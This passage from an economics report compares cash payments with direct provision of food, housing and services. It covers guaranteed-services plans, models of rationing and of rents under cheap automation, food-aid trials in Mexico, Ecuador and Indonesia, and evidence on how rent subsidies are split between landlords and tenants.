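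A canteen that well-off people also used would carry less stigma and need no means test. But Portes and colleagues estimate that an open community food service would cost £21.2 billion a year, about five times as much as the version they chose, and they treat it as an aspiration.

### Services alongside cash

Few advocates of guaranteed services want to do without cash payments. Portes and colleagues describe UBS and UBI as complementary, because people have personal needs that no service will cover, and they estimate the cost of adding a payment of £20 a week to the services. The payment would cost £44.5 billion a year, more than all four services together, but would leave the poorest tenth only £3.13 a week better off. The gain is so small largely because the payment would be taxable, and the government would abolish child benefit and deduct £20 from pensions, unemployment benefit and disability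 benefits.

Coote (2021), in *Towards a Sustainable Welfare State*, calls cash and services "two sides of the same coin". She would combine services with an income guarantee that stops anyone falling below an agreed level. However, Coote and Percy do not want to pay everyone, because they find no evidence that a UBI could achieve the more ambitious goals its supporters claim. Since Standing also wants better public services, they disagree with him mainly about whether cash should be universal.

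### Who owns the assets?

*Universal Basic Services Won't Fix Our Economy*, published in the left-wing magazine New Socialist, argues that UBS, unlike UBI, shelters people from the market. Its main objection is that both schemes leave ownership of companies and other productive assets unchanged. It also blames the 2017 plan's modest scale on its designers' insistence that new taxes cover the whole cost.

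Public housing changes who owns one important asset, and Jones and colleagues would go further by taking existing homes off the market. Coote, by contrast, deliberately leaves room for private companies and relies on licences to control them. Neither approach gives the public a stake in AI companies. Trammell and Ho note that universal basic services are rarely proposed in debates about sharing wealth after artificial general intelligence (AI that could do nearly all the work people do). Those debates mostly concern how much control citizens should have over capital.

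Ownership also affects whether the government can keep paying for services. Portes and colleagues would fund their plan by cutting the amount people can earn before paying income tax from £11,500 a year to £4,300. This would raise about £45 billion, mostly from wages. If AI drove wages down, the plan would therefore lose revenue, as would a UBI funded from income tax.

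## What cash can buy when some goods become cheap and others stay scarce

Economists generally hold that a household does at least as well with money as with goods that cost the government the same, because it can use the money to buy the goods. This argument takes prices as given. That assumption needs examining because AI could make some necessities very cheap while well-placed homes stay as scarce as ever.

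### The textbook case for cash

Take a household that has $1,000 a month and always spends 30% of its money on food.

| Monthly help | Spending on food | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| $200 in cash | $360 | $840 |
| $200 food voucher | $360 | $840 |
| $500 in cash | $450 | $1,050 |
| $500 food voucher | $500 | $1,000 |

The $200 voucher works like cash, because the household would have spent more than $200 on food anyway. The $500 voucher leaves it with $50 more food than it wants and $50 less to spend on everything else.

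Free housing restricts people more than a voucher does, because a tenant usually can't add $100 of her own to get a slightly bigger flat. Currie and Gahvari (2008), in *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, point out that everyone offered such a home would prefer its cost in cash, except those who would have chosen exactly that home. All of this assumes that people can't resell what they receive, since goods they could resell would be equivalent to cash.

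### Why governments give goods anyway

Currie and Gahvari surveyed the explanations for why governments nevertheless give so much help in kind. They find paternalism the most convincing, together with the related idea that taxpayers care about what poor people consume as well as how satisfied they are.

In their numerical example, a rich person has $525, a poor person has $100, and the rich person gets some satisfaction from seeing the poor person consume a particular good, say food. If the rich person's welfare counts twice as much as the poor person's, the best outcome is to tax the rich person $125 and spend it on food for the poor person. If the poor person received the $125 in cash instead, she would buy only $112.50 of food. She would slightly prefer the cash, because under the example's assumptions the food is worth about $123.60 to her. The argument for providing goods is stronger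 for children, because cash goes to their parents, who may not spend it as the child would wish.

The economist James Tobin held a version of this view. He thought many people accept unequal incomes but want everyone to have adequate food, housing and medical care. According to *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (Dimand, 2003), he advocated both means-tested cash payments and an equal distribution of essentials outside the market.

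Providing goods can also help a government reach people in need. Everyone wants cash, but few well-off people would accept a very small flat or join a long queue for plain food, so these offers reach mainly the poor. Economists call this self-targeting. It works only if the goods are unattractive, whereas Jones wants public luxury. Currie and Gahvari doubt that self-targeting explains much actual spending, because most programmes check people's incomes anyway and burdensome rules often put off the most disadvantaged applicants.

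Direct supply can lower prices too. Shipping food to a famine area makes food cheaper for everyone who buys it there, though the lower prices hurt local farmers. Cash and vouchers can't do this because they add to demand, not supply. Goods also protect people when prices rise, because a monthly sack of rice is worth more when rice is expensive. Cash that rose with local prices would be better still, but Finkelstein (2024), in lecture slides titled *Redistribution*, notes that governments often can't track those prices closely enough.

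Another reason to provide some goods directly instead of cash is that donors find it hard to refuse further help. If a man spends his basic income on other things and then can't pay for an operation, most governments would not leave him to die. People who expect to be rescued have less reason to buy insurance or learn a trade, a problem known as the Samaritan's dilemma. Providing the insurance or training directly avoids this. A government could not solve the problem by promising never to step in, because people could still count on charities.

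Politics also matters. When American reformers proposed turning food stamps into cash, farming interests joined advocates for the poor in opposing the change. Food stamps escaped the drastic restructuring that cash welfare went through in the 1990s.

A large theoretical literature also supports providing goods that help people work, such as childcare, because tax revenue from the extra work pays for part of the cost. Currie and Gahvari find only small effects of this kind in practice. The argument would be even weaker if AI made the extra work worth little.

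### Prices or rations when there is not enough

When an essential good is scarce, a government can let its price rise or ration it. Martin Weitzman (1977) asked which method better serves the people who need the good most.

He assumes a fixed supply of $\bar{x}$ units per person. People differ in how much of the good they need, which he writes as $\varepsilon$, with an average of zero. They also differ in how much an extra dollar matters to them, $\lambda$, which averages one and is higher for poorer people. The two are unrelated, so rich and poor people have the same range of needs. At a price $p$, each person buys

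$$x = A - B\lambda p + \varepsilon$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. A high price therefore puts off poor people more than rich people.

Weitzman's ideal is to give each person $\bar{x} + \varepsilon$, which is what they would buy if everyone had the same income. He assumes the government can't tell who needs more, and compares giving everyone an equal ration with letting the price rise until demand matches supply. He measures each method's error by the average squared gap between what people get and the ideal.

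An equal ration ignores differences in need, so its error is the variance of needs, $V[\varepsilon]$. A market responds to needs but also to incomes, which gives it an error of $B^2\hat{p}^2V[\lambda]$, where $\hat{p}$ is the market price. The market does better when

$$V[\varepsilon] > B^2\hat{p}^2V[\lambda]$$

Suppose there are 10 units per person, $A$ is 16 and $B$ is 1, so the market price is 6. Half of the people need 12 units and half need 8. $\lambda$ is 0.5 for rich people and 1.5 for poor people in the very unequal society, and 0.75 and 1.25 in the more equal one.

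| Person | Ideal | Equal ration | Market, very unequal incomes | Market, more equal incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 12 | 10 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Rich, low need | 8 | 10 | 11 | 9.5 |
| Poor, high need | 12 | 10 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Poor, low need | 8 | 10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |

When incomes are very unequal, the market gives 11 units to a rich person who needs 8 and 9 units to a poor person who needs 12. An equal ration of 10 units each comes closer to what both need. The market does better when incomes are more equal. It would also do better in the very unequal society if needs varied more. If half of the people needed 14 units and half needed 6, the ration's squared error would rise from 4 to 16, while the market's would stay at 9.

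Equal rations therefore suit goods that people need in similar amounts, such as drinking water. Insulin should be allocated by medical need, which doctors can assess, rather than rationed equally or sold to the highest bidder.

If AI widens inequality, $V[\lambda]$ may rise, which would strengthen the case for rationing scarce essentials. But because $\lambda$ can't fall below zero, a few AI owners becoming vastly richer would barely affect the variance. It would rise much more if half of the population lost its wages and the other half kept them. A cash guarantee would help the market work better in that case by raising the incomes of people whom high prices exclude. So Weitzman's model supports rationing only to the extent that cash payments fail to close the income gap.

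Weitzman also leaves out what happens to the money buyers pay, which he warns might be the most important consideration. Selling a scarce good at a high price looks much better if the proceeds go to the poor.

### Selling scarce goods below the market price

Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, include the revenue in their model, where a government has a fixed stock of goods of varying quality, such as public flats. The government can see some facts about people, such as their current income, and can learn what they are willing to pay, but it has to infer how much help each person needs.

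A government should give the lowest-quality goods free to the people in a low-income group who are willing to pay least, if people in the group are needy on average, all of them want the good, and the government can't simply pay the group cash. It should use a lottery if there aren't enough free goods, and offer the group better goods at a discount.

Unwillingness to pay can also be evidence of need, because a patient who won't pay much for an important treatment is probably poor. So a cheap service with a long wait will attract mainly poorer patients, while richer ones pay to be seen sooner. But for cheap everyday goods, what people will pay depends mostly on taste, so the market allocates them better even if the government cares a lot about equality.

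Being able to pay people cash weakens the case for free goods but doesn't remove it. Akbarpour and colleagues find that a government that can pay the needy group directly should never give the good free to the whole group. In their worked example, such a government should hand out at most about 20% of the goods by lottery.

Free goods for a needy group are easier to justify when the alternative is a UBI, because a UBI spreads the same money over everyone. This is the comparison used in the University College London plan.

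For public housing, Akbarpour and colleagues suggest allocating the most basic homes by lottery at a low price and charging more for better homes, because some eligible tenants can afford to pay quite a lot. They think food stamps can reasonably be free and the same for everyone who qualifies, since recipients are similarly poor and can choose their own food.

Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution through markets*, find that when sellers are much richer than buyers, the best policy is a kind of tax on sales, with the proceeds paid to the buyers in cash. When buyers differ greatly from one another, a price cap may be better, even though some of them will then go without. Kang and Watt (2024), in *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution*, find that people's ability to leave a public scheme and buy privately limits how much a government can redistribute, but strengthens the case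 for allocating some of the good outside the market.

### What happens to rents when other things get cheap

None of these models includes AI. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) asks what happens to the price of scarce goods when machines make other goods cheap.

Song's economy has three goods. Machines make the first, and its price falls as they become more productive. The second is in fixed supply, like land in a good location. The third stands for everything else. People consume it directly, firms use it up in making the automated good, and it serves as the unit for all prices. If people have the same relative preference for the second and third goods, then

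$$p\bar{S} = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}(M - qX)$$

- $p$ is the price of one unit of the scarce good and $\bar{S}$ is the number of units, so $p\bar{S}$ is the total rent.
- $M$ is the economy's total stock of the third good.
- $q$ is the price of the automated good and $X$ is the quantity people buy, so $qX$ is total spending on it.
- $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights people put on the scarce good and the third good.

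When people spend less on automated goods, they have more left to bid for scarce ones. Suppose $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, $M$ is 100, and there are 10 units of housing. If people spend 40 on automated goods, total rent is 60 and each unit of housing costs 6. If that spending falls to 10, total rent rises to 90 and each unit costs 9, so a payment of 6 that used to cover a full unit now covers two-thirds of one.

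This doesn't necessarily leave tenants with less housing, because they too have saved money on automated goods. Suppose ten people each have 10 to spend, and one of them also owns all the housing and collects the rent. At first, each spends 4 on automated goods and half of what remains on housing. A tenant has 6 left, spends 3 on housing and gets half a unit. When her spending on automated goods falls to 1, she has 9 left, spends 4.5 on housing and still gets half a unit. She would lose out if her wages fell, or if the government cut her payment because the average price of goods had fallen.

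The owner occupies 5.5 of the 10 units in both cases. Song shows that, once people's consumption of automated goods is settled, each person's share of the scarce good is a weighted average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of the scarce asset. Equal incomes therefore do not produce equal housing if one person owns the land.

But cash could fix this. If the government taxed away the whole rent of 90 and divided it equally, everyone would have 18 left after buying automated goods and could afford one unit at the same price of 9. Standing's proposal to fund equal dividends from levies on land works similarly. A UBI funded by a tax on wages would leave the rent with the owner.

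### When the result reverses

Cheap automation can also push rents down. Suppose the price of the automated good falls from 1 to 0.1. If people then buy 100 units instead of 40, spending on the good falls to 10 and housing costs 9, as in the earlier example. If they buy 500 units, spending on it rises to 50 and housing costs only 5. Rents rise only if the quantity people buy grows proportionally less than productivity.

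When everyone is alike, the outcome depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. If $v(x)$ is the satisfaction they get from $x$ units, Song measures this by

$$\rho = -\frac{x\,v''(x)}{v'(x)}$$

Rents rise when $\rho$ is above one, fall when it is below one, and stay the same when it equals one. In Song's simulations of a huge increase in productivity, the scarce good's price rises by 7.1 when $\rho$ is 1.8 and falls by 3.7 when $\rho$ is 0.6.

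People can only eat so much, so cheaper food will probably leave them with more to spend on rent. Their demand for AI services may be much harder to satisfy. In the model, making automated goods uses none of the scarce good, but data centres need land and grid connections. Heavy use of AI might therefore raise the price of both, even where the formula implies lower prices.

### The cheapest way to guarantee a minimum

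Song also compares cash with free supplies of the automated good. As in the textbook case, recipients are at least as satisfied with cash that costs the government the same amount. But supplying the good directly is the cheapest way to ensure that each of $N$ people consumes at least $g$ units, at a total cost of $qNg$. If the government gave people this sum in cash, some would spend part of it on other things and consume less than $g$.

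Guaranteeing 100 people 5 units each of a good would cost 500 when the price is 1, but only 50 when the price is 0.1. By lowering prices, AI could make some in-kind guarantees very cheap. In a simulation with 500 varied people, direct supply raised the lowest consumption from 2 units to 5, but left people less satisfied on average than cash would have. Someone who agrees with Gough that everyone must have enough of each essential may accept that loss. The result assumes that the state can supply the good as cheaply as a private company.

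These results come from theory and simulations, and Song uses no data on actual rents. Song also assumes that competition forces companies to pass on their lower costs. An AI company with a monopoly could keep its prices high, and tenants would then save little on automated goods.

### Can supply grow?

Song's example keeps the amount of housing fixed. If builders responded to the higher rents by adding 5 units, the price would return to 6, because the total rent of 90 would be spread over 15 units. This ignores the resources used in building. Weitzman also assumes a fixed supply, though he notes Tobin's point that the choice between prices and rations can depend on how much supply responds.

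Interfluidity's blog post *Price rationing* (2023) argues that the case for allocating goods by price depends on how production responds to demand. Higher demand leads mainly to more production in competitive industries, but mainly to higher prices where a few companies dominate and supply chains have little slack. The post argues that such price increases hardly matter for designer handbags but can matter enormously for food, water and housing.

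How much more of a good people can buy with a guaranteed income depends on how much its supply grows when the price rises. Suppose the guarantee raises total spending on a good by 10%, and each 1% rise in its price increases supply by $\eta$%. The price then rises by roughly $10/(1+\eta)$%. If supply can't grow at all, the price rises by the full 10% and people get no more of the good. If $\eta$ is 4, the price rises by about 2% and people get about 8% more.

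A tax-funded payment may add less to demand than its size suggests, because the tax leaves taxpayers with less to spend. In Song's model, the payment raises the price of the scarce good only if recipients would spend more of an extra dollar on it than taxpayers would have. Redistribution to the poor can therefore raise or lower rents.

Direct provision avoids the problem only if it adds to supply. A council that buys existing flats and lets them cheaply changes who lives in them without adding any homes. Building new flats adds homes, though usually fewer than the council builds, because public building displaces some private building. Whether the council can add homes depends on why supply was short. If planning rules prevent private companies from building, the same rules may stop the council. If companies hold back because scarcity keeps their profits high, the council can build more itself.

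Cash works well for goods that companies will produce more of when people have more to spend. If companies won't produce more but the state can, direct supply gives people something that cash can't. If nobody can produce more, as with homes beside a particular park, neither guarantee can give everyone what they want, and the government has to choose whether to allocate the good by price, rationing or lottery.

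## Food: rations, vouchers and cash compared

Food offers the best evidence on whether people do better with money or with goods, because several governments and aid agencies have given cash to some poor households and food to others like them. *Revisiting the “Cash versus Food” Debate* (Gentilini 2015) reviewed comparisons from ten developing countries. Neither cash nor food was consistently better for people's diets, though cash and vouchers tended to cost much less to deliver.

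These schemes topped up people's incomes rather than replacing them. Gentilini reports that the average safety-net payment across 69 countries is worth about 23% of poor people's income or consumption. The evidence is therefore weaker for people who would have to live on the payment alone, as some might if AI took away their wages.

### Do people eat worse when they get cash?

Mexico's government compared food with cash when it introduced a food assistance programme, the Programa de Apoyo Alimentario, in late 2003. It picked 208 poor villages in the south at random. Poor households got monthly boxes of food in half the villages, cash in a quarter and nothing in the remaining quarter. Nearly nine in ten households in the first two groups qualified. The box contained staples such as corn flour, beans, rice, oil and fortified powdered milk, and would have cost about 206 pesos ($20) in village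 shops. The cash payment was 150 pesos, because the government based it on the wholesale price of the food.

Cunha (2012), in *Testing Paternalism*, scaled up the effects of the cash to match the value of the box. With this adjustment, the estimated rise in monthly food consumption was about 50 pesos per person with the boxes and 46 pesos with cash, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

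People given food boxes and people given cash did eat different things. In the box villages, nearly all the extra food consisted of items from the box, while people with cash spent only about a quarter of their extra food money on those items. They bought more fruit and vegetables instead, 18 pesos' worth per person against 10 in the box villages, though this gap is only marginally significant. Families who received powdered milk drank a lot of it and cut back on liquid milk.

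Recipients spent very little of the cash on vices. Spending on junk food and sweet drinks rose by about 2 pesos per person under either form of aid, and spending on alcohol and tobacco didn't rise significantly. The surveyors usually interviewed the woman heading the household, who may not have known how much everyone else drank. But other purchases account for the whole payment, so any unreported spending on alcohol was probably small.

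The boxes may have improved children's intake of some nutrients more than cash did. The share of young children getting the recommended amount of iron rose by 11 percentage points more with boxes than with cash, and the share getting enough zinc by 9 points more. Part of the difference may reflect the higher value of the box, which Cunha could not adjust for here. After about a year of support, there was little difference in children's height, weight, sickness or anaemia, though a year is a short time in which to detect differences in growth.

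Neither form stopped people working. Skoufias, Unar and González found in *The Impacts of Cash and In-Kind Transfers on Consumption and Labor Supply* that the Mexican programme reduced poverty and left overall participation in work unchanged, although recipients moved from farm work into other jobs.

A trial in Ecuador found larger differences. *Cash, food, or vouchers?* (Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2014) followed 2,087 households of Colombian refugees and poor Ecuadorians in seven northern towns. In 2011 the United Nations World Food Programme gave some of them aid worth $40 a month for six months, as cash on a bank card, supermarket vouchers for a list of nutritious foods, or a parcel of rice, lentils, oil and tinned sardines. All recipients also had to attend nutrition classes.

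| Change compared with no help | Food parcel | Cash | Voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of food eaten | +20% | +14% | +15% |
| Calories | +21% | +12% | +18% |
| Score for variety and frequency of foods | +12% | +11% | +16% |

The differences in the first row could be due to chance. The parcel's advantage over cash in calories is statistically significant, and so is the voucher's advantage over cash in variety.

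The parcel added so many calories because it contained more of some foods than people would have chosen. It included 8 kg of lentils, while the typical household had been eating about 2 kg of pulses a month. This is a standard example of a transfer large enough to change what people consume. Whether the change is good depends on how much they already eat. In households that started below 2,100 calories a day per adult, the parcel raised calories by about 28%, compared with 19% for vouchers and 12% for cash. People who already have enough don't need the extra, and Hidrobo and colleagues cite Mexican research in which both food and cash led women to gain weight, especially those who were already obese.

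Studies from the United States, where food stamps are the main form of food aid, disagree about whether stamps do more than cash. Gentilini quotes Barrett's 2002 assessment that food stamps raise the nutrients available to a household by two to ten times as much as the same value of cash income. But Hidrobo and colleagues point to later work by Hoynes and Schanzenbach, who used the staggered introduction of food stamps across counties and found that stamps raised food spending by about as much as the same amount of cash would have, as textbook theory predicts for small vouchers.

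### What delivery costs

Food parcels cost more to deliver than vouchers or cash because they are heavy and someone has to store, move and hand them out. Figures from the Ecuador trial imply that delivering $40 of help cost about $11.50 as food, $3.30 as vouchers and $3 as cash. Hidrobo and colleagues use these delivery costs to calculate the cost of improving people's diets by 15%, and parcels are the most expensive option on every measure. The ranking changes if the $40 itself is included in the cost.

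| Cost of a 15% gain | Food parcel | Cash | Voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories, delivery cost only | $8.19 | $3.74 | $2.73 |
| Calories, including the transfer | $37 | $54 | $36 |
| Variety score, delivery cost only | $14.33 | $4.08 | $3.07 |
| Variety score, including the transfer | $64 | $59 | $41 |

(The figures that include the transfer assume that a payment half as large would have half the effect.)

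Counting only the delivery cost makes sense if the $40 benefits the family however they spend it. A family that buys shoes with some of the cash is better off, even though its calories don't rise. A health ministry with a fixed budget that wants only to improve nutrition would count the full cost, and would find that parcels add about as many calories per dollar as vouchers and many more than cash. Vouchers do well by either method because they let people choose among foods and the supermarket handles the storage and transport.

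In Mexico, buying in bulk offset much of the waste. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) estimates that of the 206 pesos' worth of food in a box, households would have eaten 116 pesos' worth anyway. They ate another 35 pesos' worth only because it came in the box, and presumably sold the remaining 55. If they valued the extra 90 pesos' worth at a third of its shop price, the whole box was worth 146 pesos to them.

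The government had paid 150 pesos for that food and estimated that distributing it cost another 30. It spent 180 pesos to provide a benefit worth 146 pesos, or 81 centavos per peso spent. Providing 150 pesos in cash cost 170, including 20 for distribution, which works out to 88 centavos per peso. Cash still provided more per peso, but the gap was much smaller than the waste alone would suggest, and it would have been far larger if the government had paid village prices for the food.

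Indonesia's food aid shows how much the delivery method can matter even when the intended benefit stays about the same. The government had been giving poor households rice. It then randomised the switch to electronic vouchers of about equal value across 105 districts. People could spend the vouchers on rice and eggs at a network of private agents. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues found in *Electronic Food Vouchers* that the households meant to benefit received 46% more assistance in the voucher areas. Among the poorest 15% of households, poverty fell by 20%. People got better rice and ate more eggs.

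*Food vs. Food Stamps* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, adds that administrative costs fell substantially but overall leakage did not change. The intended households therefore probably gained because rice was no longer shared with people who were not on the list, rather than because theft fell. This is evidence against loosely run rice deliveries more than against food aid itself. It also isn't evidence for unrestricted cash, since people could spend the vouchers only on food.

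### What the payments do to local prices

Because delivered food adds to supply, prices should be lower in villages that receive it than in villages that receive cash.

Cunha and colleagues used prices from 360 shops in the Mexican trial to measure how food boxes and cash affected local prices. In villages where the government delivered boxes, the prices of the foods in them fell by 3.7% relative to villages that got nothing. Cash raised the prices of the same foods by only 0.2%, too little to distinguish from zero. This is reassuring for advocates of cash, because the payments were large, about 7% of all income in the villages that received them.

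But the average conceals large differences between villages.

| Villages | Price of the boxed foods with boxes, compared with cash |
|---|---|
| All | 3.9% lower |
| Poorer, smaller and more remote half | About 5% lower |
| Other half | About 2.5% lower (could be chance) |
| Shops seem to have market power | 5.5% lower |
| Shops seem to have little market power | No difference |
| Prices rarely move with Mexico City's | 6.3% lower |
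| Prices usually move with Mexico City's | 0.6% lower (could be chance) |

Competition and links to outside markets seem to explain most of the pattern. A shopkeeper near a large town can restock cheaply when customers have more to spend, and she loses them to a rival if she raises prices. Neither is true in a remote village with one or two shops. Remoteness and poverty alone are less reliable guides, because the difference between the first two halves in the table could be due to chance.

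The role of competition follows from a standard formula for the price that $N$ identical shops will charge:

$$p = \frac{d + Nc}{N + 1}$$

Here $c$ is what each unit costs the shop and $d$ is the price at which customers would buy nothing. Suppose a bag of flour costs shops $1 and $d$ is $2. A single shop charges $1.50, while nine competing shops charge $1.10. If cash payments raise $d$ to $2.20, the single shop raises its price by 10 cents and the nine shops raise theirs by only 2 cents. The same increase in demand adds more to the single shop's profit than to the combined profit of the nine.

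In the less developed Mexican villages, lower prices made the boxes worth 28 pesos a month more than cash to a typical household, or 14% of the transfer. This estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect could be zero. It also leaves out the effect on sellers. Farm profits were slightly lower in the villages that got boxes than in those that got cash, though that difference could also be due to chance.

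Indonesia's results are similar. The switch from rice to vouchers had little effect on rice prices overall, but Banerjee and colleagues found modest increases in remote villages.

These results are limited evidence about a national basic income because both programmes reached only a small share of people. The Mexican programme reached less than 1% of the country's households, so it barely affected the factories and farms that supplied the village shops. In Ecuador, only about 2% of people in the two main towns received anything. A payment to everyone could raise the prices that suppliers charge, even in places with plenty of shops.

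Rich countries also have places like the remote villages. Cunha and colleagues note that poor American neighbourhoods often have few grocery shops and high food prices. They cite Hastings and Washington, who found that American grocery shops charge more at the time of the month when food stamp recipients do most of their shopping. Vouchers don't protect recipients from these higher prices.

### A ration as insurance

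An example shows how much a ration protects people when a bad harvest raises food prices. Suppose a family eats 40 kg of grain a month and has $60 of other income. It can receive either $20 in cash or 20 kg of free grain. The table shows how much money the family has left after buying the grain it still needs.

| Price of grain per kg | Left with $20 in cash | Left with a 20 kg ration | Cost of the ration to the government |
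|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | $64 | $52 | $8 |
| $1.00 | $40 | $40 | $20 |
| $1.60 | $16 | $28 | $32 |

If all three prices are equally likely, the two forms are worth the same on average and cost the government the same. But the ration gives the family more when it is short of money and less when it has plenty. Because free grain covers half of what the family eats, a price rise costs it half as much. This helps a very poor family, which may have to skip meals or sell a goat if it has only $16 left. The government takes on the risk and pays $32 in a bad month, but it can borrow or draw on stocks bought after a good harvest.

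Price swings of this size do occur. Gentilini cites an analysis of 20 years of prices in Malawi that found average seasonal swings of around 60%. Recipients tend to favour food when prices are high, as they did in Ethiopia when the price of wheat jumped in 2008.

Cash that rises with the price of grain would give the family in the example the same protection as the ration. An emergency programme in Malawi's Dowa district did this, and it protected households until prices began to fall just before the next harvest. Devereux, whose assessment Gentilini quotes, thought most governments and donors could not manage the administrative and budgetary flexibility it required. Digital payments have probably made the administration easier since then, but they don't help with the budget. An attempt in Zambia to maintain the value of cash payments drew heavily on contingency funds.

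Swaziland (now Eswatini) tried a simpler compromise in 2007–08. For six months before the harvest, people received half a ration of maize, beans and oil, and the value of the other half in cash.

Indexed cash has another weakness in places with few shops. If grain is expensive because little of it has reached the village, raising everyone's payment mostly raises the price again, while delivering grain reduces the shortage. But rations help only if they arrive, and people with cash can at least look for food elsewhere.

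### Where each form works better

In a town with competing shops and fairly stable prices, the case for delivering food is weak. Families in the Mexican trial ate about as much with cash as with food parcels, their children were about as healthy a year later, and they could also buy medicine or school supplies. If a government specifically wants to improve diets, the Ecuador results favour a voucher for a wide range of nutritious foods over a parcel of rice and lentils. A particular deficiency, such as low iron, may justify supplying one fortified food to the people who have it, but not running a national grocery service.

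Supplying food directly is better where shops are few, roads are poor or prices swing sharply, and for people who are eating far too little. The case for it is strongest when several of these conditions apply at once, because extra cash then does the least to bring in more food.

It is harder to know what would happen in a rich country where many people had lost their wages. Food made up about 60% of household spending in the Mexican villages, but makes up about 13% for the average American household. An American family living on a cash guarantee would have a large rent to pay, and might cut back on food to keep its home. We can't tell from the trials how often this would happen, but a large enough food voucher would prevent it.

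### If AI makes food cheaper

AI could lower the cost of farming, processing, transporting and selling food. Competition between shops would determine how much of the saving reached shoppers. In the flour example, suppose automation cuts the cost of a bag from $1 to 40 cents. Nine competing shops would reduce their price from $1.10 to 56 cents, passing on 54 of the 60 cents saved. A single shop would reduce its price only from $1.50 to $1.20 and keep half the saving. The same payment would then buy almost twice as much flour where nine shops compete, but only a quarter more where there is one. A public supplier that sold flour at cost or gave it away would help most where there is least competition.

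Cheaper delivery would remove much of the food parcel's disadvantage. In Ecuador, handing out food cost about $8.50 more per household each month than handing out cash, and driverless trucks and automated warehouses could shrink that gap. Parcels would still contain food that people don't want, such as 8 kg of lentils. Letting each household choose what goes in its parcel would solve that problem, but it would also turn the parcel into a voucher with free delivery.

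The same machines could also make cash work better in remote places. If a village can order from distant suppliers at little extra cost, its shopkeeper loses the power to raise prices and its food prices follow those in the city. That would remove one of the main reasons for sending food instead of money, if several suppliers were willing to deliver.

A ration would still be useful if food were cheap in normal years, because automated farms can still lose a harvest to drought. Guaranteeing a fixed quantity of food would cost little in most years and would help most in the bad ones. People with no wages would need some entitlement to get even very cheap food, but the government could afford to make it much more generous, whether it provided cash, vouchers or the food itself.

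## Housing: rent support and public homes compared

A city may need years to add homes, so when a government helps tenants with their rent, landlords can raise rents and keep part of the money. Economists use the word "incidence" for who ends up with the benefit once prices have adjusted. Estimates of landlords' share of rent support range from about a tenth to nearly four-fifths.

### How landlords and tenants share a subsidy

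The split depends on how strongly tenants and landlords respond to rents. Let $e_D$ be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which tenants' demand for housing grows when their rent falls by 1%. Let $e_S$ be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the amount of housing landlords provide grows when rents rise by 1%.

Suppose the government pays $100 a month towards the rent of every home, and landlords respond by raising rents by $a$. Tenants then pay $100 - a$ less than before. Extra supply is proportional to $e_S \times a$ and extra demand to $e_D \times (100 - a)$. Rents settle where the two are equal, which gives

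$$\text{landlords' share} = \frac{e_D}{e_D + e_S}$$

With $e_D$ at 0.6 and $e_S$ at 0.2, landlords keep $75 of the $100. If $e_S$ is 2.0, they keep only about $23.

Housing supply responds much more to prices in some cities than in others. *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing* (Eriksen and Ross, 2015) uses estimates by Albert Saiz that put the supply elasticity at 0.60 in Miami, 5.45 in Wichita and 1.75 in the average American metropolitan area. These figures assume that builders have had some time to respond. Supply hardly responds anywhere in the first months, so landlords should gain most just after a subsidy begins.

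### What happened when governments changed rent support

Two British studies of housing benefit, a means-tested payment towards rent, reached nearly opposite results. In 1996 and 1997 the government lowered the maximum benefit for new claimants only. In *The incidence of UK housing benefit*, Gibbons and Manning (2006) compared new claimants with existing ones. The new claimants' benefit fell by 10–15% and their rents by 6–11%, which implies that landlords bore between 60% and two-thirds of the cut.

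The government cut the benefit again in 2011 and 2012, this time for about a million households. It lowered the cap on support from the median local rent to the 30th percentile, which covers only the cheapest 30% of homes. Existing claimants lost money at different times, depending on the month their claim began. Brewer, Browne and colleagues (2019), in *The curious incidence of rent subsidies*, used this timing to compare otherwise similar tenants, in a sample of 239,723. Rents barely changed, and tenants bore about 90% of the cut in the short run.

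A landlord share of 10% implies that supply was nine times as responsive as demand, which seems odd over a few months. This may be because landlords could let to tenants without benefits, so the supply of homes to claimants was more flexible than the overall supply.

Brewer and colleagues explain the difference between the two studies by how much housing the affected tenants could give up. The 1990s cuts hit people with unusually high rents, who could move somewhere cheaper. The later cuts reached people in modest homes, who had little to give up. Two groups in the later study resembled the earlier claimants: single people aged 25–34, who lost support for a flat of their own, and large families, who lost support for a fifth bedroom. Because these tenants could leave, landlords had to respond, and they bore more than a third of the cut for both groups. The young single people became 17 percentage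 points more likely to live in shared accommodation.

In the early 1990s, France extended housing benefits to all low-income households, including students. Fack (2006), in *Are housing benefit an effective way to redistribute income?*, found that each extra euro of benefit raised new claimants' rents by 78 cents. Students used the money to leave home, which increased demand for housing, while the number of homes hardly grew.

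*Housing subsidies* (Grislain-Letrémy and Trevien, 2023) compared similar French urban areas that received different amounts of housing subsidy. For flats with one or two rooms, the subsidies raised rents in the late 1990s but had no significant effect between 2000 and 2016, because investors had added one-room flats. The supply of larger homes did not respond, and their rents stayed higher. Tenants without a subsidy also paid more. About 40% of private tenants received one, so landlords could allow for it when setting rents, before knowing who would apply.

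The American debate also centres on this spillover. Housing vouchers let poor tenants rent from private landlords, but most eligible households never get one. In *Rent Vouchers and the Price of Low-Income Housing*, Susin (1999) estimated that vouchers had raised rents for low-income households by 16% on average in the 90 largest metropolitan areas. Poor households without vouchers paid $8.2 billion more in rent, while voucher holders gained $5.8 billion, so on these figures the programme made poor tenants as a group worse off.

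That estimate is probably too high. Susin compared rents in 1974 and 1993, and Eriksen and Ross warn that other factors, such as changes in the quality of homes in poor neighbourhoods, may have raised rents in the cities with many vouchers. Eriksen and Ross followed individual homes through a large expansion of vouchers between 2000 and 2002 and found no overall effect on rents. Rents did rise for homes near the maximum rent a voucher would cover, especially in cities where housing supply was slow to respond. Rents for the cheapest homes fell, presumably because voucher holders moved out of them.

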